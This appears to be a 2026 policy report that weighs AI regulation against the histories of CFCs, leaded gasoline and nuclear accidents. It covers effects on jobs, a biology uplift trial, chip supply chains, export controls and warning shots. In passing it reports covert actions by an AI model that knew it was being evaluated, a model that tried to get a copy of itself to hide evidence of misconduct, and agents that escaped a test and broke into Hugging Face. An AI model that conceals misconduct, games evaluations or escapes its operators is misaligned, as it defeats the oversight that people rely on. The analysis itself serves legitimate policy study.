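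A harder test fixes this for a while, but it doesn't help with models that behave differently when they suspect a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The share of tests in which it did so fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it suspected it was being tested, and the researchers found that this suspicion made covert actions rarer. They couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from this effect.

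METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation, and OpenAI had reported that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because staff who catch clumsy misconduct would probably catch worse misconduct too. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it.

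### Young workers and AI-exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors looked for harm in anonymous payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent. In the other three it rose by about 10 percent. The exposed groups therefore employed about 19 percent fewer young people than if they had also grown by 10 percent (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022).

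Total employment held up, and companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, which makes it less likely that the occupations were simply in decline. The losses were concentrated in work that people handed over to AI and did not appear where they mainly used it as an aid. They were also largest in the states that used AI most. Hill had looked for the same kind of gradient when judging whether smoking caused cancer.

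Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless write that they have not estimated a causal effect. Three of their own checks explain why:

- The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed, young people's employment in them has fallen about 30 points from its 2020 peak, and about 13 of those points only undo the boom.
- Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean that education is the real cause, or that AI is best at what universities teach.
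- In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points and could have been zero, while the payroll data gave 13. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of the difference.

### The rival explanation

Remote work spread to many of the same occupations shortly before AI did. It may make junior staff less attractive to employers, because they are harder to supervise and learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared occupations with low and high exposure to each change, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, AI and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in one model, the remote work effect held,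 while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing gives their explanation some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on their own payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job. That may explain part of the disagreement, but neither team can settle it easily because the occupations most exposed to AI are often also the most exposed to remote work. The two measures rank occupations similarly, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Evidence that separates them has to come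 from exceptions such as receptionists and bank tellers, whose work AI can do but who can't do it from home. Doll and Hill had a similar difficulty in 1950, when they could find very few men who had never smoked.

But the effect Doll and Hill found was so large that Cornfield could rule out a hidden gene as the explanation. A 19 percent gap in employment is too small to rule out other causes in this way, since fairly ordinary differences in schooling, remote work or pandemic hiring could produce it. Remote work and AI may also have acted together. If remote work turned office tasks into files and messages that AI could then handle, as Forked Lightning suggests, there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

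AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much, and the amount matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve the problems of remote work, while a decline caused by AI would call for more drastic measures. They stress that their results stop in 2025 and do not rule out strong effects of AI on work.

### A trial with laboratory novices

A randomised trial avoids this overlap, because chance decides who gets the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether chatbots could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working alone on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus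 from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading chatbots without the usual safety filters. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent.

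This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make novices into virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they made no difference. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. An 80 percent chance would have required roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely.

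People with chatbots got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they mastered growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to think less of them, and people without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

The results were also out of date when they appeared. Two newer models came out during the trial, and six months passed between its end and publication. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do. The trial will be harder to repeat as AI spreads, because the researchers had to block chatbots and AI search summaries to keep a comparison group without AI. Judge Wright saw the same difficulty with lead, because everyone breathed it.

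### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive first. The swine flu programme of 1976 was a mistake of acting on thin evidence, while Kehoe's rule on leaded gasoline led to waiting too long.

Waiting is reasonable only if the evidence will improve, and that depends on somebody collecting it. The committee that cleared leaded gasoline in 1926 asked for further public research, which never happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their employment figures every month, so anyone can see whether the gap keeps growing after the shift to remote work has settled. Evidence on capabilities may be getting worse, as models reach top scores on the tests and learn to recognise them.

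The dilemma is also less severe for some rules than for others. If the warning proved wrong, a ban on a kind of model would be a much heavier burden than a duty to keep records and show them to independent researchers. Sharing records would also shorten the wait for better evidence.

### Who holds the data

Companies hold most of the data that could settle these questions, and they decide who sees it. ADP's payroll records are confidential, and because ADP removes employers' names, Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't check which employers use AI. To find out how people use AI at work, they relied on summaries that Anthropic publishes about conversations with its model, Claude. Naam, who argues that real work lags behind the benchmarks, used little or no data from Anthropic because it has released less than OpenAI.

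Outside evaluators can see more than they could a few years ago, but on terms the developers agree to. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR did not change any conclusions as a result, but it notes that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

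METR saw far more during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. Its staff examined training data on internal models, computing budgets and forecasts, and interviewed employees. They found progress that outsiders could not have measured, because the models behind much of the speed-up were unreleased. Some of this evidence was weak, however. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, employees using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

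Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. According to a German version of METR's statement in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. That is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might speed it up elsewhere. But METR admits that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

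According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". People outside the company can't check whether she is right, because an unreleased model leaves no trace they can sample, as illegal CFC-11 did in the air.

### Borrowing from environmental health

Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time*, a newsletter essay, argues for regulating AI like chemicals and radiation. In the 1970s, American agencies reached wildly different risk estimates from the same studies, and both industry and campaigners sued them. The National Academy of Sciences responded in 1983 with a report known as the Red Book. The Academy told agencies to ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm changes with the dose, how much people are exposed to, and what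 overall risk follows. It also told them to keep those scientific questions separate from the decision about how much risk to accept. AI developers now often do both, choosing the tests and deciding whether the results justify a release.

The relationship between dose and harm causes the most argument, because researchers usually have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and the choice of assumption can largely determine the result. Suppose 1,000 units of a substance give cancer to 10 people in 100. If harm is proportional to dose at every level, one unit gives cancer to 1 person in 10,000, or 10,000 people in a population of 100 million. If there is a threshold at 50 units, one unit harms nobody. American radiation rules have long been based on proportional harm. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption and adopt fixed limits, without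 citing new evidence.

Where regulators accept a threshold, they add a safety margin. They often take the highest dose that did not harm laboratory animals and divide it by 100, because people may be more sensitive than animals, and some people are more sensitive than others.

Parts of this approach would work for AI. Ranking jobs by exposure is already a crude measure of dose. Hong and colleagues also checked whether people who used chatbots more were better at growing cells, and found no clear relationship. But an hour of conversation is not a standard dose in the way that a microgram of lead is. Elicitation acknowledges that a small change to a model can alter how safe it is, whereas the physics of radiation stays the same. It also acknowledges that limits on systems that produce text raise questions of free expression that limits on industrial chemicals don't.

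Safety margins would also shrink. If time horizons double every four months, models that start a hundredfold below a dangerous level would reach it in a little over two years, about as long as a standard cancer study in rats takes. A margin is also little use against a sudden failure, such as a system escaping its operators' control, because such a failure need not grow with exposure.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected to the whole method for a different reason. He feared that ever finer measurement would become a permanent excuse to delay action on harms already obvious to the people suffering them. In response, the essay proposes starting with narrower systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A regulator can count how often such a tool ranks one group of applicants below another, even though no single rejected applicant could prove that the ranking caused the rejection.

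## Does AI have cheap substitutes and few producers?

Americans could give up CFC spray cans based on a forecast partly because few companies made CFCs and pump sprays were a cheap replacement. The same conditions would make it easier to act on a warning about AI that might be wrong. One end of AI's supply chain has fewer producers than CFCs did, but the other has a growing number. Safer alternatives exist for some jobs, but nobody sells one that could replace a general AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself.

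### From the chip factory to the data centre

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia and others design the chips, and a contract manufacturer makes them using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent them out. The shares below come from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI, and a post for investors, *ASML’s Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*.

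| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% (Samsung 6%, China's SMIC 5%) |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US) | About 70% |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (US) | 71% |

TSMC's 75 percent covers chips of every kind, including those for phones and cars. Its position in AI is stronger. It makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's HAI research institute. Nvidia's lead is less secure because the big cloud companies now design their own chips. But TSMC makes those chips too, and Broadcom and Marvell together have about 95 percent of the business of helping to design them.

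The supply of AI chips resembles that of CFCs, which fewer than half a dozen companies dominated. A few governments, chiefly those of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could restrict the supply of advanced chips. But they could not simply cut output, as the Montreal Protocol did, because most AI chips don't go to the frontier developers people worry about. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that these developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Regulators would have to track the chips and check what they run.

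Cloud companies are well placed to do that checking, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. Current American state laws impose no duties on cloud companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, while an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered computing providers as well. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

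### Counting the developers

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the best model a company can be and still count. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. By May 2026 at least four companies, all American, had a model that scored 155 or more: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. If the cutoff is lowered to 150, the best model's score in August 2025, the list also includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot.

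Moonshot lets anyone download its models. Its Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The lag is longer for some skills, and in October Epoch put it at six to seven months for cyberattacks and other security work (listed on its *Open-weight models* page). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this summer's open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

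If the leading companies stopped tomorrow, others might therefore reach the leaders' current level within months. It could also take much longer, because followers learn from leaders. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of training their models on Claude's answers. If much of the catching up is copying, the followers would slow down once they had nothing new to copy. The four-month figure doesn't measure how fast they could progress alone.

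Open-weight developers also need fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Grok 4, an American model that came out half a year earlier and scored slightly lower, took about 86 times as many, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 17 times as many as Kimi K2.5 took. Controlling chips is therefore a better way to limit who can build the leading models than who can follow a few months behind.

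Prices have also fallen. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the cost of matching the model behind the first ChatGPT on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in about two years. The average price of AI text processing fell 97 percent between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That average mixes strong and weak models, so it isn't the price of a fixed capability, but it shows how little many users now pay.

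Once a capability is a few months old, AI looks more like fossil fuels. Many companies in several countries can supply it, users everywhere rely on it, and no small group of producers could withdraw it by agreement.

### What a safer substitute would be

One possible substitute for general AI is a narrow system built for a single job. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and can't write emails or hack into a bank. A drug company that needs protein shapes loses nothing by using it instead of a general model. But a company that wanted narrow systems for all its office work would need dozens of them, and general models keep overtaking specialised ones. In 2024, DeepMind's purpose-built mathematical systems reached silver-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later, a version of its general model, Gemini, reached gold.

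Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, proposed a second candidate with his colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The system would have no goals of its own. It could help researchers choose an experiment but would not run the laboratory.

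Limiting AI systems to answering questions would remove much of what customers now pay for. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, businesses use Claude for coding, research and complex workflows. Their staff would have to do most of that work themselves. A determined user could also turn a question-answering system into an agent by asking it which step would best achieve some goal, carrying out the step with a simple program, and asking again.

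Bengio's group also suggests using Scientist AI as a guard on ordinary agents. The guard would estimate the chance that an action would cause harm and block it if the chance was too high. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and the guard stops 95 percent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless ones. The customer loses about ten useful actions a day, and a harmful one gets through about every 20 days. Many customers would probably accept that, which makes the guard more like a catalytic converter than like unleaded gasoline. It would work less well against an agent that learned which harmful actions the guard tends to miss.

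The third candidate is an ordinary general model that its developer has trained and tested to a higher standard. This option loses the least usefulness, but the extra work takes time. A company that spends four extra months on testing may release a model no better than one people can download for free.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written soon after the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI, whereas solar power did eventually become cheaper than coal. I think this is partly wrong. A business doesn't want an agent that deletes its files or lies to its staff, so it will pay for some kinds of safety. It has much less reason to pay for safety that protects strangers, such as safeguards against another customer designing a virus.

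Buyers accept weaker models for many jobs. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. The figures cover only one platform, but they suggest that customers use cheap models for routine work and pay for the best on hard problems. A safer model that was both weaker and more expensive would suit neither kind of work.

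Better substitutes may still come, as they did for CFCs after a treaty created a market for them. No rule creates a similar market for safer AI, and the effort to build it is small. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million. Anthropic has since promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers.

### What a slowdown would cost the companies

CFCs made up about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. But Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that it earns "substantially all of our revenue" from AI. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Quarterly growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, which implies third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion.

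Anthropic also reported a first-half loss of $80.7 billion in its prospectus, mostly an accounting effect. It had issued notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed on paper rose with the company's value. Its operating loss was $693 million. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable because it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

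Other figures are less certain. Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion a week earlier, but those figures are only what people said they might pay. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly twice the $417 billion above. The difference seems to be contracts that Anthropic could still cancel or has only planned. OpenAI is as dependent on AI as Anthropic, but it has filed no comparable accounts and plans to delay its own listing until 2027. Reports of its revenue rely on its own statements or unnamed sources.

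Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it sells anything. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running. It expects that to happen in December. In the first half of the year its revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month.

A pause would also hurt AI companies quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic alone stopped releasing models, its customers could move to a rival's newer ones, so it would lose much less if every company stopped. DuPont preferred an international treaty to another national ban for the same reason. This incentive fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others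 do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position, since they would still have advertising revenue. But DuPont expected to profit from replacements, and no AI developer has a safer product it could sell at a premium.

The companies' suppliers and investors would lose as well. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent computers to it and resell its models. The International Monetary Fund fears that if AI earns less than expected, share prices will fall, debts will be harder to repay and promised revenue will not arrive. A strict rule could cause the same problems. Governments may hesitate to impose one for that reason, as Britain did when tobacco supplied more than a tenth of its revenue.

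### Do large companies want rules that hurt small ones?

Critics often suspect that large AI companies ask for regulation because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. The CFC case gives this some support, since small producers could not match DuPont's investment in replacements. But the main American proposals have mostly spared small companies. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, so they probably didn't expect it to protect them from smaller rivals.

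Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support after lawmakers amended it, and it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. JD Supra, a legal news site, cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the law's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Smaller companies would therefore eventually come under the law's basic rules, but the revenue test would still exempt them from the heaviest duties.

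Large companies have also spent money to prevent regulation. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

The suspicion of self-interest is more justified when a rule would mainly burden a company's competitors. Anthropic supports tight limits on chip sales to China, where Moonshot offers a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic may sincerely believe the security argument, but its support is weak evidence of that, because the limits burden Moonshot far more. Its promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic accepted that burden alone. DuPont's support for a CFC treaty was also self-interested, but the treaty worked.

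### Would the United States gain by acting alone?

The United States expected to gain from controlling CFCs even if it acted alone. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI, and whether the United States would gain from acting alone probably depends on the harm. If chatbots are making American teenagers more isolated, or hiring software is rejecting qualified people, most of the benefit of an American rule would stay in the United States, as it did with leaded gasoline.

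Cyberattacks and engineered viruses cross borders, as would an AI system that escaped its operators' control. If American companies alone slowed down, the United States would be safer only until others caught up, which would not take long. Stanford HAI considers the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI's figures suggest a lead of several months, since the strongest open-weight models it lists are Chinese.

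The case for an American slowdown is stronger if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. It is also stronger for anyone who highly values a few extra months of safety research before the most dangerous systems arrive. But a government that regards AI mainly as a race with China will see losing its lead as a harm in itself. Ozone policy did not face this problem, because no country wanted to lead in CFCs for the sake of its security.

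### Export controls and Montreal's trade limits

American controls on chip exports are the closest thing in AI policy to Montreal's limits on trade with non-members. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rules also cover foreign factories that use American technology. The Dutch government has separately kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China.

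Export controls appear to have limited how many AI chips China has. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and their share had fallen over time. The controls have done less to hold back the quality of Chinese models. The shortage may matter more for running models than for training them, because serving millions of users takes many chips.

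The chip controls lack most of what made the Montreal Protocol's trade limits effective at bringing countries into an agreement. Those limits no longer applied to a country once it joined. China can't get advanced chips by accepting safety rules, because there is no agreement to join, so it has a strong reason to build its own chip industry. SMIC had another record quarter this autumn, helped by local demand and by orders that moved from overseas, and Huawei's share of AI chips is small but growing.

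The United States also accepted limits on itself under the Montreal Protocol, while its export controls don't restrict American developers. American officials haven't always treated the controls as a safety measure either. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its stronger chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the sales.

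The Montreal Protocol offered money as well as penalties. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* argues that its Multilateral Fund was both its least noticed part and its most effective. By 2023 the fund had paid out more than $4 billion, and China was among the largest recipients. A similar bargain for AI might give chips to any country that let inspectors into its data centres and accepted the same limits as everyone else. Dependence on TSMC and ASML would make the bargain enforceable, but only until China can make enough advanced chips without them.

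## Have the AI incidents of 2026 brought binding rules?

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a controlled OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Other leading developers have also disclosed incidents, but by early November none had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

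Nearly five months after the break-in, the United States had not adopted a binding federal safety rule in response. Congress had several competing bills, and the companies had signed a voluntary accord. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments negotiated two binding treaties in about the same time.

### Why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to cooperate after a warning shot, an event that shows a larger danger before it arrives. The Option Space, a newsletter on international AI policy, checked whether four past shocks had led to international agreements.

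In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people fled. The United States tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body. Other governments sent observers but signed no treaty, because the harm had stayed in one country and Americans could fix the faults themselves.

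The Chernobyl accident spread fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet Union admitted that anything had happened. Within five months governments had negotiated two conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Soviet Union had already joined, could organise this quickly because it already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted and lawyers who could draft treaties.

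The ozone hole was also discovered while negotiations were under way. The Option Space adds that DuPont already had profitable substitutes for CFCs, but Dugoua found that most of the work to make them usable came after the treaty.

Although COVID-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl and the World Health Organization already existed, countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Rivalry between the United States and China hindered the negotiations, as did the dispute over whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

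The Option Space concludes that a warning shot is more likely to produce an agreement when five conditions hold:

- an institution is ready to act
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- governments have compatible interests
- a solution is available

The study calls this "a rough map", which seems right because it draws five conditions from four main cases. It also counts only international agreements, but harm doesn't need to cross a border to change the law in one country. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors, according to AI Impacts.

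Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, also expects that rapid progress on global AI rules may require a crisis. Of its examples, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 is probably the most similar to the Hugging Face break-in. After WannaCry, governments strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies.

Famous accidents can get too much credit for the changes that follow them. AI Impacts notes that before Three Mile Island, American nuclear rules were already tightening and companies had cancelled many planned plants. The AI rules of 2026 may likewise have been under way before that year's incidents.

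### A stricter test

Some writers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development set a higher bar, counting a warning shot as successful only if it leads governments to restrain that development in time. In their view, the event must happen early enough and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and respond by opposing further development rather than buying more AI to defend themselves.

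Few of the events people usually imagine meet all these criteria. An engineered pandemic would be vivid, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped create the virus, and demand for AI-designed vaccines would grow. A cyberattack could be easier to trace. In 2021 an attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the southeastern United States, and the White House became directly involved. But a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours left little impression outside the security profession. If attacks become slightly worse each year, people may get used to them. The same writers think it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response.

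The response to mad cow disease suggests that this test puts too much weight on whether people blame the right cause. In the mid-1990s British people began to fall ill from the disease, which had spread among cattle through their feed. It had little to do with genetically modified crops, but AI Impacts reports that opposition to such crops rose by double digits in many European countries over the next few years, and the European Union in effect stopped approving them.

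*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives another, darker example of people using an event to pursue a goal they already had. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to them, because some officials already wanted to do so. Having a policy ready matters, but the stricter test leaves it out when grading events because a policy's readiness doesn't depend on the event.

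### Rating the Hugging Face break-in

The table rates the July break-in against both sets of criteria.

| Condition | Which test uses it | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution ready to act | Option Space | No | No international body for AI has the nuclear agency's expertise and standing |
| Harm crosses borders | Option Space | No | The agents broke into one company |
| Compatible interests | Option Space | No | President Trump opposes a slowdown, partly because of China |
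| Solution available | Both | Partly | Congress has several bills but no agreement |
| Clear cause | Both | Yes | OpenAI said that its own agents did it |
| Early enough | Stricter test | Unclear | Nobody knows how much time is left |
| Vivid | Stricter test | No | The incident caused no known deaths or very large losses |
| Sudden | Stricter test | Yes | OpenAI disclosed it all at once |
| Unexpected | Stricter test | Partly | The agents left their test, but people already feared AI hacking |
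| Turns people against AI development | Stricter test | Partly | Most Americans want AI to slow down, but most also want to stay ahead of China |

The rating for cause is the most surprising one. The Option Space expected responsibility for harm from AI to be hard to assign, since a failure could come from the model, the way a company used it, or an attacker. In this incident, OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause. But it also said that the break-in happened during an evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, so anyone who wants to play the incident down can say that ordinary users never see models under those conditions. Lead companies argued similarly after the refinery deaths of 1924.

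The break-in was a weak warning shot under both tests, so the lack of a treaty isn't surprising. Five months is also a short time to judge by, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol more than two years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

### Which responses bind anyone

Several of the binding rules that now apply to AI companies were on their way before July.

| Measure | Binding? | Under way before July 2026? |
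|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, both passed in 2025 |
| European Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models, from August 2026 | Yes | Yes, under the AI Act of 2024 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Only if it passes | Introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if it passes | Yes, as a draft in June |
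| Anthropic's draft bill | Only if it passes | Yes, as a policy framework in June |
| US rule on renting restricted chips abroad, November 2026 | Yes | Unclear, since it came out during a scandal at Nvidia |

The European powers took effect within weeks of the break-in and could easily be mistaken for a response to it, but lawmakers had set the date two years earlier.

Six company heads, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House accord with Trump after the incidents. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety but relies on what Trump calls "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Because it includes outside auditors, the accord goes further than the tobacco companies' Frank Statement of 1954, but a company that ignores the accord breaks no law.

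The AI Kill Switch Act came closest to a direct response. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so they had probably prepared much of it already, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and could order a shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

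But the bill probably wouldn't have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and applies to systems a company offers to others. The July agents started inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The exemption makes sense for ordinary safety tests, in which developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, but it also exempts tests that developers lose control of. On 26 November the bill was still in committee.

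### The dispute over state laws

Congress is debating how strict a federal law should be and whether it should replace state laws. Replacing them could leave developers with fewer binding rules than they have now. The debate over replacing state laws began before the break-in. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have blocked state rules for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

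That draft became the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. In November Trahan proposed changes that would let states keep stricter laws and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu would also reject a bill that stops states from going further. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, but their draft would also override state laws.

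Anthropic's draft would require large developers to test their models, admit outside evaluators and report serious incidents. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge to block the model.

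This standard is based on risk, so an incident that did little damage could still count as evidence. But it requires more of the government than the court did in the *Ethyl* case, where the EPA could make its rule first and needed only a rational basis for it. Requiring the danger to be foreseeable and near-term would suit a case where a model is about to help an attacker, but it would do little about harm that builds up over years.

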